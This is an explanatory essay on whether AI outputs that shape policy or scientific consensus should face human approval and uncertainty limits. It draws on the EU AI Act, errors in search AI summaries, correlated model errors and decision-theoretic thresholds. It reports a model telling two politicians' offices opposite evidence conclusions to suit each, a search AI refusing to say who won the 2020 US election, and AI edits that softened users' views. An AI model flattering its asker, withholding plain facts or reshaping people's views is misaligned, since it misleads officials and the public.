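# Human approval and uncertainty limits for AI outputs that shape policy or scientific consensus

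## What is being proposed, and the argument for it

Officials in several governments now use AI chatbots to research and draft advice for ministers. Suppose a transport official asks one, "What's the best approach to reducing urban traffic congestion?" The chatbot may reply that congestion pricing, a charge for driving on busy roads at busy hours, is the most efficient solution, that it cuts peak-hour traffic by 15 to 25 per cent, and that an economic consensus supports it. Or it may reply that expanding public transport addresses the root cause and serves all income groups equally. This case comes from the guidelines *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, 2026), which consider both replies factually defensible. If the official uses one of them in a ministerial brief and a manager approves it, a city may get a road charge or a tram line partly because of how that reply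 framed the problem.

The proposal is for a release gate, a rule that nobody may publish or act on an AI output that shapes policy or scientific consensus until it has met two conditions. First, someone must have stated how uncertain the output is, and that uncertainty must fall within a fixed limit. Second, a named person with the power to refuse must have approved the release. The British Ministry of Defence instead leaves individual staff to verify the AI-generated information they use, according to Thomas (2026) in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*.

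### The outputs in question

The proposal concerns population-level outputs, meaning those that can affect many people at once. Policy advice is the most familiar kind. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has described trying an AI tool on a pension bill and finding its suggestions astonishing, "even down to specific wording". His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends one or two hours a day with a chatbot to structure his thoughts. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (2026), by the research and campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, reports both remarks. It also reports that Wildberger's ministry, answering a freedom of information request, said he had not used chatbots at all as minister. Such conflicting accounts are a problem for any gate on AI outputs, because it can hold back only what somebody recognises as an AI output.

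AI systems also help allocate public resources. One British government department uses a model to select applications for urgent support for officials to check more closely. Officials still make the payment decisions, and the department says it assesses the model for fairness. But Chichet points out in *AI in UK Public Services* that the model's signals influence which applications officials escalate, delay or treat as routine, so the model has an effect before any official makes a decision.

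Another kind of output summarises what science has established. In May 2025 the White House's Make America Healthy Again Commission released a report that cited fabricated sources, which Haber (2026) attributes to the likely use of generative AI. Officials first dismissed the problem as one of formatting, and a revised version followed. A single output can also both give policy advice and summarise a science, as when a chatbot recommends congestion pricing because "economic consensus" supports it.

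### The two conditions

An uncertainty limit sets the lowest estimated reliability, or the widest error range, that an output may have and still be released. A transport department might refuse any traffic forecast with a range wider than ten percentage points. The chatbot's "15 to 25 per cent" would just pass. Whether it should pass depends on whether the range expresses doubt about the effect in this city or only the spread of results across cities that have already tried a charge. Gray (2024) argues more generally, in *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, that a system that represents its own uncertainty gives people a way to question and check its outputs.

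A limit based on a system's stated confidence is useful only if that confidence matches results. A system is calibrated if about 90% of the claims it gives 90% confidence are true, and likewise at other confidence levels. Calibration describes many answers taken together, so a single answer can't be calibrated. Calibrated confidence can also be uninformative. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, in a place where it rains on three days in ten, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

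In a small test, AlgorithmWatch asked a language model to answer two emails about AI regulation. One came from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong rules, and the other from the office of Merz, who leads the centre-right and worried about the burden on firms. Both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote to the first office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to the second that it favoured caution, with "Medium confidence" each time. It did not reverse its answer in every variant of the test. But a model that did this consistently on questions with two possible answers would be right at most half the time, and all its answers would pass a limit set at "medium".

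A system can also abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person when its confidence is too low. An uncertainty limit can therefore work without human approval, because the software can release whatever clears the limit and withhold the rest. Approval can also work without a limit, as in the congestion case, where a manager reads the official's record of what the chatbot contributed and then clears the brief or sends it back, without any figure for the chatbot's reliability. So a government could adopt either condition alone, and evidence against one need not count against the other.

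Human approval is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence or without checking it. A reviewer may set aside what a local expert told her because the software gave a different answer, or she may not look for mistakes because she assumes the software is right. In both cases, the file shows that a person approved the output.

### Four measures that are not release gates

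Governments and AI companies already use safeguards that superficially resemble a release gate, such as testing a model before launch. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). That decision addressed what people might do with the model, so it could not settle whether a particular brief written with it months later is correct. The difference lies in the unit of approval, which can be a single output, a batch of outputs, or the whole system that produces them. A release gate may in principle use any of these, but if it approves a system, the approval must be for a stated use and rest on evidence of how reliable the outputs are in that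 use.

Labelling tells readers that a machine wrote something. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body, recommends in a policy statement that all AI outputs carry a label, and the European Union has a labelling rule for some published text. Singapore's regulator chose instead to describe the tool, with a voluntary "chatbot info card" that covers a chatbot's capabilities, limitations and complaint channels, according to MLex's *Singapore issues transparency guidelines for generative AI chatbots* (2026). None of these measures blocks an output, so a wrong brief with a label still reaches the minister, who must judge whether to trust it.

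*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) uses contestability, controllability and authority as the three tests of whether human involvement in a decision has any substance. Contestability is clearly valuable in allocation decisions, where someone whose urgent payment is late because of a mistaken risk signal needs a way to object. But people can appeal only after a decision has been made, and only if they know it has gone against them, so commuters cannot appeal against a paragraph in a brief they have never seen.

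The remaining measure differs from a gate, although it also holds outputs back until people decide to release them. On 5 December 2026 two AI companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Doubt about the results was not the reason for these restrictions. By the companies' account, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

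A release gate holds an output back because it may be wrong, so more confidence is a reason to let it through, whereas more confidence in a dangerous finding is a reason to be stricter. Anthropic had acted differently in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The two cases differ in the damage that disclosure might do, which an uncertainty limit does not measure.

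### The argument in four premises

The case for the gate, put as strictly as possible, runs as follows.

1. Errors in population-level outputs reach many people.
2. The reliability of these outputs can be measured well enough to compare it with a limit.
3. A person who must approve an output before release catches enough of the errors.
4. Waiting for the measurement and the approval costs less than the harm that they avoid.

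Therefore, nobody should publish or act on such an output until its uncertainty has been stated and judged acceptable, and a responsible person has approved it.

The premise about reach rests partly on a model's capacity to repeat one error to many users. Officials who misread the literature on their own will probably make different mistakes, but a hundred who put similar questions to the same model may all receive the same mistake and take their agreement for confirmation. Haber describes a further route, in which a government report carries invented citations into later policy decisions. Refuting the premise would require showing that most such errors stop early, either because ministers ignore the faulty paragraph or because other departments, journalists and courts correct it before anyone acts. The health report can support either side, since its false sources did come to light, but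 only after publication.

Measurement could fail in two ways. Stated confidence might not track the truth, in which case comparing it with a limit achieves nothing, and other methods of estimating reliability might do no better. Or there might be no correct answer to measure confidence against. Analysts can check whether congestion pricing cuts traffic by 15 to 25 per cent, but they cannot check in the same way whether it is the "best" approach, because that depends on how much weight the minister gives to efficiency and to low-income commuters. If most policy advice consists of such value judgments, an uncertainty limit applies to only a small part of it. Elliott argues in *Deploying AI in Uncertain Environments* that uncertainty is a valuable part of human judgment in public decisions, not only a defect to minimise. On that view, a rule that favours confident drafts could favour the wrong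 ones.

The premise about human approval depends on the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer stops. It fails if that rate is low in real working conditions, or if it starts high and falls as reviewers get used to the tool. The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports evidence of the second problem. In his research, people who received direct answers from an AI system came to rely on it more over time, and when it later went wrong they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola (2026) concludes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that governments should test whether officials can still detect failures after long exposure to AI.

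How many errors are "enough" depends on the costs, so this premise leans on the last one. A rough calculation shows how. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate, and *H* the average harm of a wrong output. Some correct and useful outputs will also be blocked or delayed, which is called wrongful refusal; let *f* be the share of correct outputs that suffer it and *B* the average loss each time. Let *C* be the cost of reviewing one output. Leaving aside whatever the uncertainty limit stops by itself, approval pays when

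*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *C*.

As an invented example, suppose 5 of 100 briefs are wrong. A reviewer who detects 60% of the wrong briefs stops 3 of them. If the same reviewer also wrongly holds up 2% of the 95 good briefs, about 2 good briefs are held up. Requiring approval is then worthwhile if the harm from the 3 bad briefs would exceed the loss from holding up the 2 good ones plus the burden of 100 reviews. It easily might if one of the 3 recommends a bad pension reform. It might not for routine summaries, and better detection would not change that if the errors do little harm.

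The premise that mistakes do more harm than delay fails where delay is harmful and mistakes are minor or easy to reverse. Governments buy these AI tools largely for speed. The *Deputy Prime Minister speech at the OpenAI Frontiers conference* praised a British tool that analyses responses to public consultations in a fraction of the time civil servants would need, so that policymakers can "act sooner". If a person must then reread every response, most of the time saved is lost.

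### The argument from accountability

Someone could reject all four premises and still want a person to approve the output. IBM taught its staff in a 1979 training manual that a computer should never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it accountable. Burke (2026), in *Agency and Accountability in the Age of Agentic AI*, quotes the line as a boundary that held for decades. Applied to government, the argument is that people subject to a public decision are entitled to someone who can explain it, defend it and lose office over it. A model cannot lose office, so a named person must approve its output, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than that person.

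This argument supports human approval but gives no reason to set an uncertainty limit. A low detection rate does not directly refute it, because it does not depend on the approver catching errors. However, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement, and Crick adds that a reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on an independent judgment in the time available. If approvers generally lack these, signing off only makes them take the blame for a decision they had no real chance to change.

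The argument also supports this approval requirement only if accountability depends on approval before release. Ministers already answer to parliament for thousands of letters and decisions they never see. If that is enough accountability, a named person could answer for an AI system as a whole, and nobody would need to approve each output.

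## Which outputs count as influencing a population

The argument's first premise, that errors in population-level outputs reach many people, is too broad because it also applies to horoscopes, which few people think should need official approval. Wide reach probably justifies a stricter rule only when combined with another factor. The most likely factors are shared error, meaning the same mistake wherever people use the same model or data, and the difficulty of reversing the effect.

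A text's reach can extend beyond its readers to other people it affects. The brief on congestion pricing might have four readers and change the journeys of half a million commuters, so a gate that counted only readers would miss it.

An output is reversible only if its effects can be undone. A city can take down a web page with the wrong voter registration deadline in minutes, but people who missed the real deadline because of it still can't vote in that election. Reach and irreversibility both raise *H*, the average harm of a wrong output in the earlier calculation, but shared error is harder to fit into that calculation.

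### How a shared error differs from many separate ones

Suppose ten cities each take advice that has a 10% chance of being wrong. If they use ten advisers who err independently, on average one city gets wrong advice, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If all ten get the same answer from the same model, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that every city gets wrong advice and a 90% chance that none does.

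So sharing a model does not make errors more frequent, but it leaves no city that got the answer right and whose different result might have alerted the others. Whoever discovers a shared error can also correct it everywhere at once, and a shared model that is wrong only 5% of the time halves the average number of mistakes. Ten cities might reasonably accept this trade-off for traffic lights but not for flood defences.

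Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can make outcomes worse even when the algorithm is more accurate and nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, with some error, or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

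If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second always gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own independent ranking, its favourite would sometimes have been someone else, who was still available. The theorem needs two conditions, and the first makes this advantage exact. Let π and σ be two independent rankings of equal accuracy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the true values of the candidates whom π places first and second. Then

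E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0.

One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first candidate is on average better than its second. The other is that a firm does better, on average, when the rival that chooses before it has a less accurate ranking.

Given both conditions, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does, even though the two would hire better people overall if both relied on their own judgement. A firm that switches to the algorithm takes the best candidate from its rival more often, and it has no reason to consider the rival's loss.

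The theorem shows only that such an algorithm exists, not that shared algorithms usually do harm. A nearly perfect ranking would give the two firms the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The mechanism also depends on rivalry. It applies to two agencies that each pick one project to fund from the same applicants, but not to two cities considering a road charge, since both can introduce one. The more general point that does apply to policy advice is that people lose the value of an independent second opinion when everyone consults the same source.

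Asking another company's model is a limited check, because different models largely make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. They also simulated a job market in which twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank real CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About a fifth of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings were independent.

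*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, tested letting models vote as a remedy. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions with known outcomes to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. When errors correlate at *r*, averaging *n* forecasts is equivalent to averaging about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, so three models at 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people at 0.2 to 2.1. The real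 gap between models and people is probably smaller. Spiro measures error as forecast minus outcome, so an event that nobody could foresee gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. The human figures also come from earlier research on other questions.

It is less clear whether people absorb these errors. Spiro followed 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After the launch, human forecasts moved towards what the models would have predicted, but no more than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The test was too small to exclude a moderate influence. Practised forecasters on a public platform are also probably among the people least likely to copy a chatbot, and a junior official on a tight deadline may behave differently.

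### Newspapers reach millions too

Newspapers, think tanks and human advisers also reach millions of people, and in a democracy they don't need permission to do so. A think tank can persuade a government to adopt a bad pension reform with a report that no outsider has checked. It is not obvious why an AI-written report should face a stricter rule.

One reply is that requiring human approval would hold AI outputs to no stricter a standard than decent newspapers already meet. An editor reads each article before publication and can refuse it, and the publisher may have to answer for it in court. But newspapers review articles largely by choice, so the comparison supports a professional norm better than a legal duty. It also doesn't support an uncertainty limit, since editors don't have to state a margin of error.

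A more specific reply concerns shared error. Rival newspapers read one another and are keen to point out mistakes, whereas a chatbot's million answers are private, so nobody is well placed to notice that they all contain the same mistake. This reply has some force, but it assumes that human sources are more independent than they are. In Spiro's data, the errors that people made before ChatGPT already varied across subjects in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87, though over only five groups of subjects. Models may have learned some of their mistakes from the newspapers and think tanks mentioned in the objection.

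A better comparison comes from Switzerland, where voters receive an official booklet with their ballot papers. Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy* explains that the booklet must be neutral and give both sides equal space, while campaign advertising has no spending limits. Both can reach the whole electorate, but the booklet must meet a stricter standard because it comes from the state and voters are entitled to take it as neutral. By analogy, a gate is easiest to defend for a government's own AI outputs, even those with few readers. For a private company's outputs, the case for a gate has to rest on shared error and irreversible harm.

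### A label or a review: Article 50(4)

The European Union already has a specific rule for AI text addressed to the public, Article 50(4) of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It binds deployers, the organisations and people who use an AI system under their own authority, except when the use is personal and non-professional. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, explain how the Commission interprets the rule. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

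A text falls under the rule if it passes three tests. First, it must be published, meaning that a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, at the same time or one after another. A company intranet or a small private chat group doesn't count. Second, its purpose must be to inform the public by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. Third, it must concern a matter of public interest. The Commission interprets this broadly to include politics, public services, health, the environment and any scientific or economic development that people may debate. An AI-generated summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision passes all three tests, but an AI-generated fantasy novel does not. A public web page on what science has established about a vaccine would also pass.

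The deployer of such a text must disclose that an AI system generated or altered it, with a label that readers can notice without special tools. The deployer can omit the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The responsible party carries the ultimate legal responsibility, and its identity and contact details should be easy to find. This party can be a company, but the release gate is stricter because it requires a named person who can refuse release.

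The Commission also lists what does not count as review: spell-checking, having an editorial policy, and cursory approval by someone who has not engaged with the substance. Automated checks do not count either. If one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a person then corrects the grammar, the article still needs a label. So a publisher would not qualify for the exception just because its software released only highly reliable text.

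A substantive AI edit after sign-off voids the exception. Suppose an epidemiologist approves a summary saying that a drug reduces deaths "in patients over 65", and the press office then has a chatbot shorten it. If the chatbot drops those four words, the published claim is one the epidemiologist never saw and might have refused. The approval covers only the version the epidemiologist approved. The press office can label the new version or send it back for review.

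Article 50(4) lets a deployer publish unreviewed AI-written text if it is clearly labelled, and it sets no uncertainty limit. A deployer can therefore comply while publishing a labelled article that is entirely wrong, but breaks the rule by publishing an accurate one with neither label nor review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), but they punish breaches of the transparency rules rather than mistakes in the text. The rule may still lead to more review, because publishers who fear that a label will put readers off can avoid it by having someone check the facts. How often they will choose to do so is hard to predict.

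### Four hard cases

A weather service posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media. Under Article 50(4), the warning needs a label unless someone has reviewed it, because it is published, informative and of public interest. The Commission illustrates this exception with a nearly identical case, in which a public official approves AI-generated safety warnings before they go out and the civil protection agency takes responsibility for them. The warning has every property that might justify a gate, including effects that are hard to reverse, such as drownings. But a delayed warning can be as harmful as a wrong one. The service can send a labelled warning at once, whereas a strict gate would delay the warning until an official approved it.

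The *internal brief* falls outside the article because nobody publishes it. The article is meant only to ensure that readers know what they are reading, but this is a serious gap if the goal is to protect people affected by policy. A definition for the gate should include the brief when it is likely to shape a decision about many people. Its errors have more chances to be caught before they do harm, because it passes through managers, lawyers and perhaps a public consultation, but outsiders cannot correct a document they have never seen.

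A *consultant's advice to a client* on complying with regulations also falls outside the definition. That seems right in the ordinary case, where bad advice reaches one firm, which can sue. But if the consultant sends the same AI-written analysis to two hundred hospitals and they all drop the same safety check, the private letters together amount to a policy. Classifying the advice therefore requires knowing how many clients received it and whether they will act on it alike, and the three tests for text cover neither.

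The *chatbot answer* is the hardest case to classify. The Commission excludes a news summary that is available only to the user who asked for it. Its test counts the readers of each text, so a million similar answers to a million people count as a million texts with one reader each. But the reach of a shared error depends on how many people the system reaches, so a definition for the approval gate should add the answers together, at least when they repeat the same claim. Showing that they do requires evidence, because answers also vary. Google's search chatbot, AI Mode, can now draw on a user's Gmail, photos and calendar to personalise its responses (Silva, 2026). A regulator could ask a system the same question in several hundred ways and count how often it made the same mistake.

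AI can also influence opinion through texts that people regard as their own. Swissinfo reports that in a study by researchers at Oxford and Potsdam, AI models asked to improve posts on subjects such as abortion and climate change softened or reversed the writers' views. Article 50(4) does not apply when someone edits a personal post this way. A gate could hardly cover such edits either, except by testing the model beforehand.

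### AI summaries in search engines

Google's AI Overviews, the short AI-written answers that Google places above ordinary search results, combine several of these difficulties. According to the newsletter Anchor Change, Google's chief executive said in May 2026 that they reach 2.5 billion users. Most of these users did not set out to consult an AI. In the newsletter's own poll, only 9% of American voters said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or decide how to vote, while another poll found that 62% planned to use Google Search to learn about candidates.

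Whether an overview counts as "published" under Article 50(4) is debatable. If Google shows the same text to many users, the overview resembles the newspaper's AI summary, which the Commission includes. If the system writes a new text for each user, the overview is closer to the excluded chatbot answer. The practical difference may be small, because overviews already carry the heading "AI Overview", and Google could argue that this heading meets the duty to label.

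Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in the United States over 40 days. Overviews appeared on 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers broke the answers into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited. They found that 4.1% of the claims conflicted with the cited pages, and another 7.0% had no support in the text they could retrieve. Some of the unsupported claims may be true, so the 4.1% is the firmer measure of error. Citing better sites might not help, because the quality of the cited sites had little to do with whether the claims matched them.

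A test for The New York Times found false information in about one overview in ten. TechSpot applied that rate to about 5 trillion searches a year and estimated more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, assuming that every search produces an overview. If overviews appear only as often as Xu and colleagues measured, the figure is about 8 million an hour, which is still too many to check one by one.

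Many of these errors will be trivial, but even a small error in a health answer can matter. According to EMARKETER, The Guardian reported in January 2026 that an overview listed the Pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The test screens for cervical cancer, so a clear result might wrongly reassure a woman with symptoms. Other overviews gave normal ranges for liver tests without allowing for age, sex or ethnicity. Because the errors were shared, Google could correct them for everyone, and it removed some of the answers. But it did so after publication and because journalists had looked. Exposure to overviews is also much higher in health searches. *AI Overviews leans heavily on YouTube for health information*, from Digital Watch, summarises an analysis of more than 50,000 German health searches in which overviews appeared on over 82%.

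A wrong answer about an election can do harm that a later correction can't repair. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* points out that American registration deadlines and polling places differ between states and even counties, so a voter who gets information for the wrong year or state may miss a deadline. The centre examined nearly 1,000 answers from several AI platforms, and fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a separate test by the think tank ISD, 29% of chatbot answers to generic English prompts had flaws such as missing or inaccurate information. Neither test counted people who lost a vote, so they show that the risk exists but not how large it is.

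Political summaries can also share a slant without containing a false sentence. AlgorithmWatch tested AI overviews with almost 4,500 searches before three German state elections. *Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the overviews often described candidates' positions in favourable terms. Google replied that it designs its AI search features to be neutral and objective. *Restricted (Over)view* (Hertweck) describes 47,728 AI summaries from Google and Bing, collected for a Swiss referendum on limiting the population to 10 million. They contained about 940,000 references, more than half of them to just 78 web addresses. Some repetition was inevitable because all the searches concerned related subjects, but a mistake on one of those pages could pass into thousands of summaries.

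Common Sense Media's *Google Search* found that Google's AI features answered the same question differently from one search to the next, and that right and wrong answers sounded equally confident. Two users may therefore get different answers, with no sign of which to trust. They are also less likely to check the sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment in which AI overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

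Google already applies something like an uncertainty limit. It says that it shows AI overviews only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and otherwise shows just the ordinary results, but it does not publish the threshold. AlgorithmWatch found that questions about opinion polls never produced an overview, while questions about parties and candidates did so 40 to 50 per cent of the time, and it could find no system behind the pattern. In October 2026 AI Mode would not tell users in the United States who had won the 2020 presidential election, although it told users abroad. Google called this a technical gap, but Molloy (2026) objects in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that nobody outside the company can check that explanation. The refusal was wrong whatever its cause, and it affected a whole country at once.

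Courts can also control such outputs. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for an AI overview that wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) discusses the case. The headnotes to the judgment (LG München I, 2026) classify overviews as Google's own content rather than search results. Google had argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. According to the broadcaster DW, the judges rejected this argument because the overview was a self-contained statement and gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable.

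The ruling treats Google much as the law treats a newspaper, which is liable for what it publishes but doesn't need approval beforehand. Liability gives a company good reason to prevent mistakes, but it depends on someone knowing about the error and having grounds to sue, as the publishing house did. A patient who put off seeing a doctor because of a wrong summary may never connect the delay to the summary.

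## How an uncertainty limit is set

Google's threshold for AI overviews may suit questions about recipes but not vaccines, and nobody outside the company can tell because Google hasn't published it. A government that wanted to set such a threshold openly could derive it from the harm that errors would cause.

Let *p* now be the chance that an output is right, rather than the share that are wrong, and let *B* be the benefit of releasing a right output. *H* is still the harm of a wrong one. Both are measured against releasing nothing, so withholding is worth zero. On average, releasing the output is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*, which is more than zero when

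*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

The fraction on the right is the uncertainty limit. If a wrong brief does as much harm as a right one does good, the limit is 0.5. If it does 19 times as much, the limit is 0.95, and at 99 times it is 0.99. Only the ratio of harm to good matters, so officials have to say how many good briefs they would give up to avoid one bad one, but they don't have to put a price on a bad pension reform.

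### How a reviewer changes the limit

Now suppose that a person can review the output before release. As before, the reviewer stops a share *d* of wrong outputs and wrongly refuses a share *f* of right ones. Each review costs *c*. Sending an output to review is worth

*p*(1 − *f*)*B* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*H* − *c*.

The first term is the benefit of the right outputs that get through, and the second is the harm of the wrong ones that the reviewer misses. This beats releasing the output unread when

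*p* < (*dH* − *c*) / (*dH* + *fB*),

and it beats withholding the output when

*p* > ((1 − *d*)*H* + *c*) / ((1 − *f*)*B* + (1 − *d*)*H*).

Review is therefore worth its cost only for outputs between the two values. As an invented example, let *B* = 1, *H* = 19, *f* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.1, so that a review costs a tenth of the benefit of a good brief. The best policy then depends on how many errors the reviewer catches:

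| Errors caught (*d*) | Withhold if *p* is below | Review if *p* is between | Release unread if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.105 | 0.105 and 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 60% | 0.901 | 0.901 and 0.987 | 0.987 |
| 20% | 0.947 | 0.947 and 0.961 | 0.961 |
| 10% | 0.950 | (never) | 0.950 |

Of the earlier 100 briefs, 5 are wrong. Releasing all 100 unread gains 95 and loses 95, so it is worth no more than withholding them all. If the reviewer who catches 60% of errors reads them first, about 90 good briefs and 2 bad ones go out. After subtracting 38 for the bad briefs and 10 for the reviewing, the department's net gain is about 42.

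When briefs are 99% likely to be right, the same reviewer does more harm than good. Over 100 briefs, catching 60% of the errors now saves only 11.4 units, while reviewing uses up 10 and wrongly refusing briefs loses almost 5.

Some outputs are worth reviewing only if

*d* − *f* > *c*(1/*B* + 1/*H*).

In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.105, so a reviewer who rejects 5% of good briefs must reject at least 15.5% of bad ones. A reviewer who rejected good and bad briefs at the same rate would be useless even if reviewing cost nothing.

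This is a problem for the current proposal, which requires approval for every output that meets the limit. If we weigh only the burden of review against the harm from errors, approval is worthwhile only in a middle band of confidence, and outputs above that band should be released unread. Someone who wants a named person to answer for each decision can still require approval there, but has to accept that the burden of review outweighs the harm it prevents. A competent reviewer also justifies a laxer limit, since outputs with a 91% chance of being right become worth considering once someone will check them. The band's width in practice depends on measured detection rates.

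### What the model leaves out

The model counts the harm from each output separately, so one error repeated in ten cities counts as no worse than ten unrelated errors. For flood defences that is probably wrong, because a city whose defences fail needs help from neighbours whose defences held. If ten failures at once do twice as much harm as ten separate ones, *H* doubles to 38 for each city and the limit rises from 0.95 to 0.974. Shared error can also lower *d*, since a reviewer who checks a brief by asking the same AI model is likely to get the same mistake.

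The limit is lower when delay causes harm. If withholding a storm warning does harm *D*, releasing it is better when *p* > (*H* − *D*) / (*B* + *H*). With *D* = 5 in the example, the limit falls from 0.95 to 0.70. If withholding the warning is as harmful as a false alarm (*D* = *H*), the service should always release it.

The model also treats an output as either right or wrong, but a brief contains many claims. If a brief makes 20 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 82%. A department therefore has to specify whether its limit applies to each claim or to the whole brief. For the whole brief to reach 95%, each claim would need to reach about 99.7%.

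Most importantly, people disagree about *H*, the ratio of the harm a wrong forecast would do to the good a correct one would do, and measuring the model better can't settle that disagreement. A commuter who depends on her car and an official who wants cleaner air may agree that a forecast has a 93% chance of being right. If she puts *H* at 19, she should withhold the forecast, because her limit is 95%. The official should release it if he puts *H* at 9, which lowers the limit to 90%.

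### Chow's rule and confidence targets

The calculation without a reviewer is old in engineering. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives a rule for pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to decide, such as a machine that reads handwritten postcodes. The machine rejects an input if its most probable reading has a probability below 1 − *t*, where the operator chooses the threshold *t*. This rule rejects as few inputs as possible for a given error rate. Setting *t* to *B* / (*B* + *H*) gives the limit derived above. The paper also shows that the operator can, in principle, calculate the error rate without checking any answers, from how the share of rejected inputs changes with the threshold.

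All this assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when those probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule is no longer optimal and separate thresholds for different classes of input work better. By analogy, a department might need a stricter limit for legal summaries than for traffic forecasts, even where mistakes in both are equally harmful, if its model is more overconfident on legal questions.

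*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to the tests developers use to compare language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses therefore scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when unsure, just as guessing helps a student on an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examines mark answers only as right or wrong.

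"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*), so the model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. This is the release rule with *B* = 1 and *H* = *t* / (1 − *t*), since *H* / (*B* + *H*) then equals *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper misprints it as 2) and 9 for 0.9. The worked example above, with *H* = 19, has a target of 0.95.

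An auditor can check whether a model follows such targets by asking it the same questions at several values of *t* and comparing the error rates. The model never has to state a probability, which suits a gate on ordinary prose. But models don't follow targets automatically. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train models on targets given in the prompt, which did not make them behave differently at different targets. The paper offers a training method meant to fix this.

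Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty should ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that the targets for comparing models can be "somewhat arbitrary or even random" as long as the question includes them. A release gate can't use an arbitrary limit, because it would block good advice or release bad advice for no reason. But a transport department knows much more than a test designer about what its briefs are for.

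### Conformal prediction

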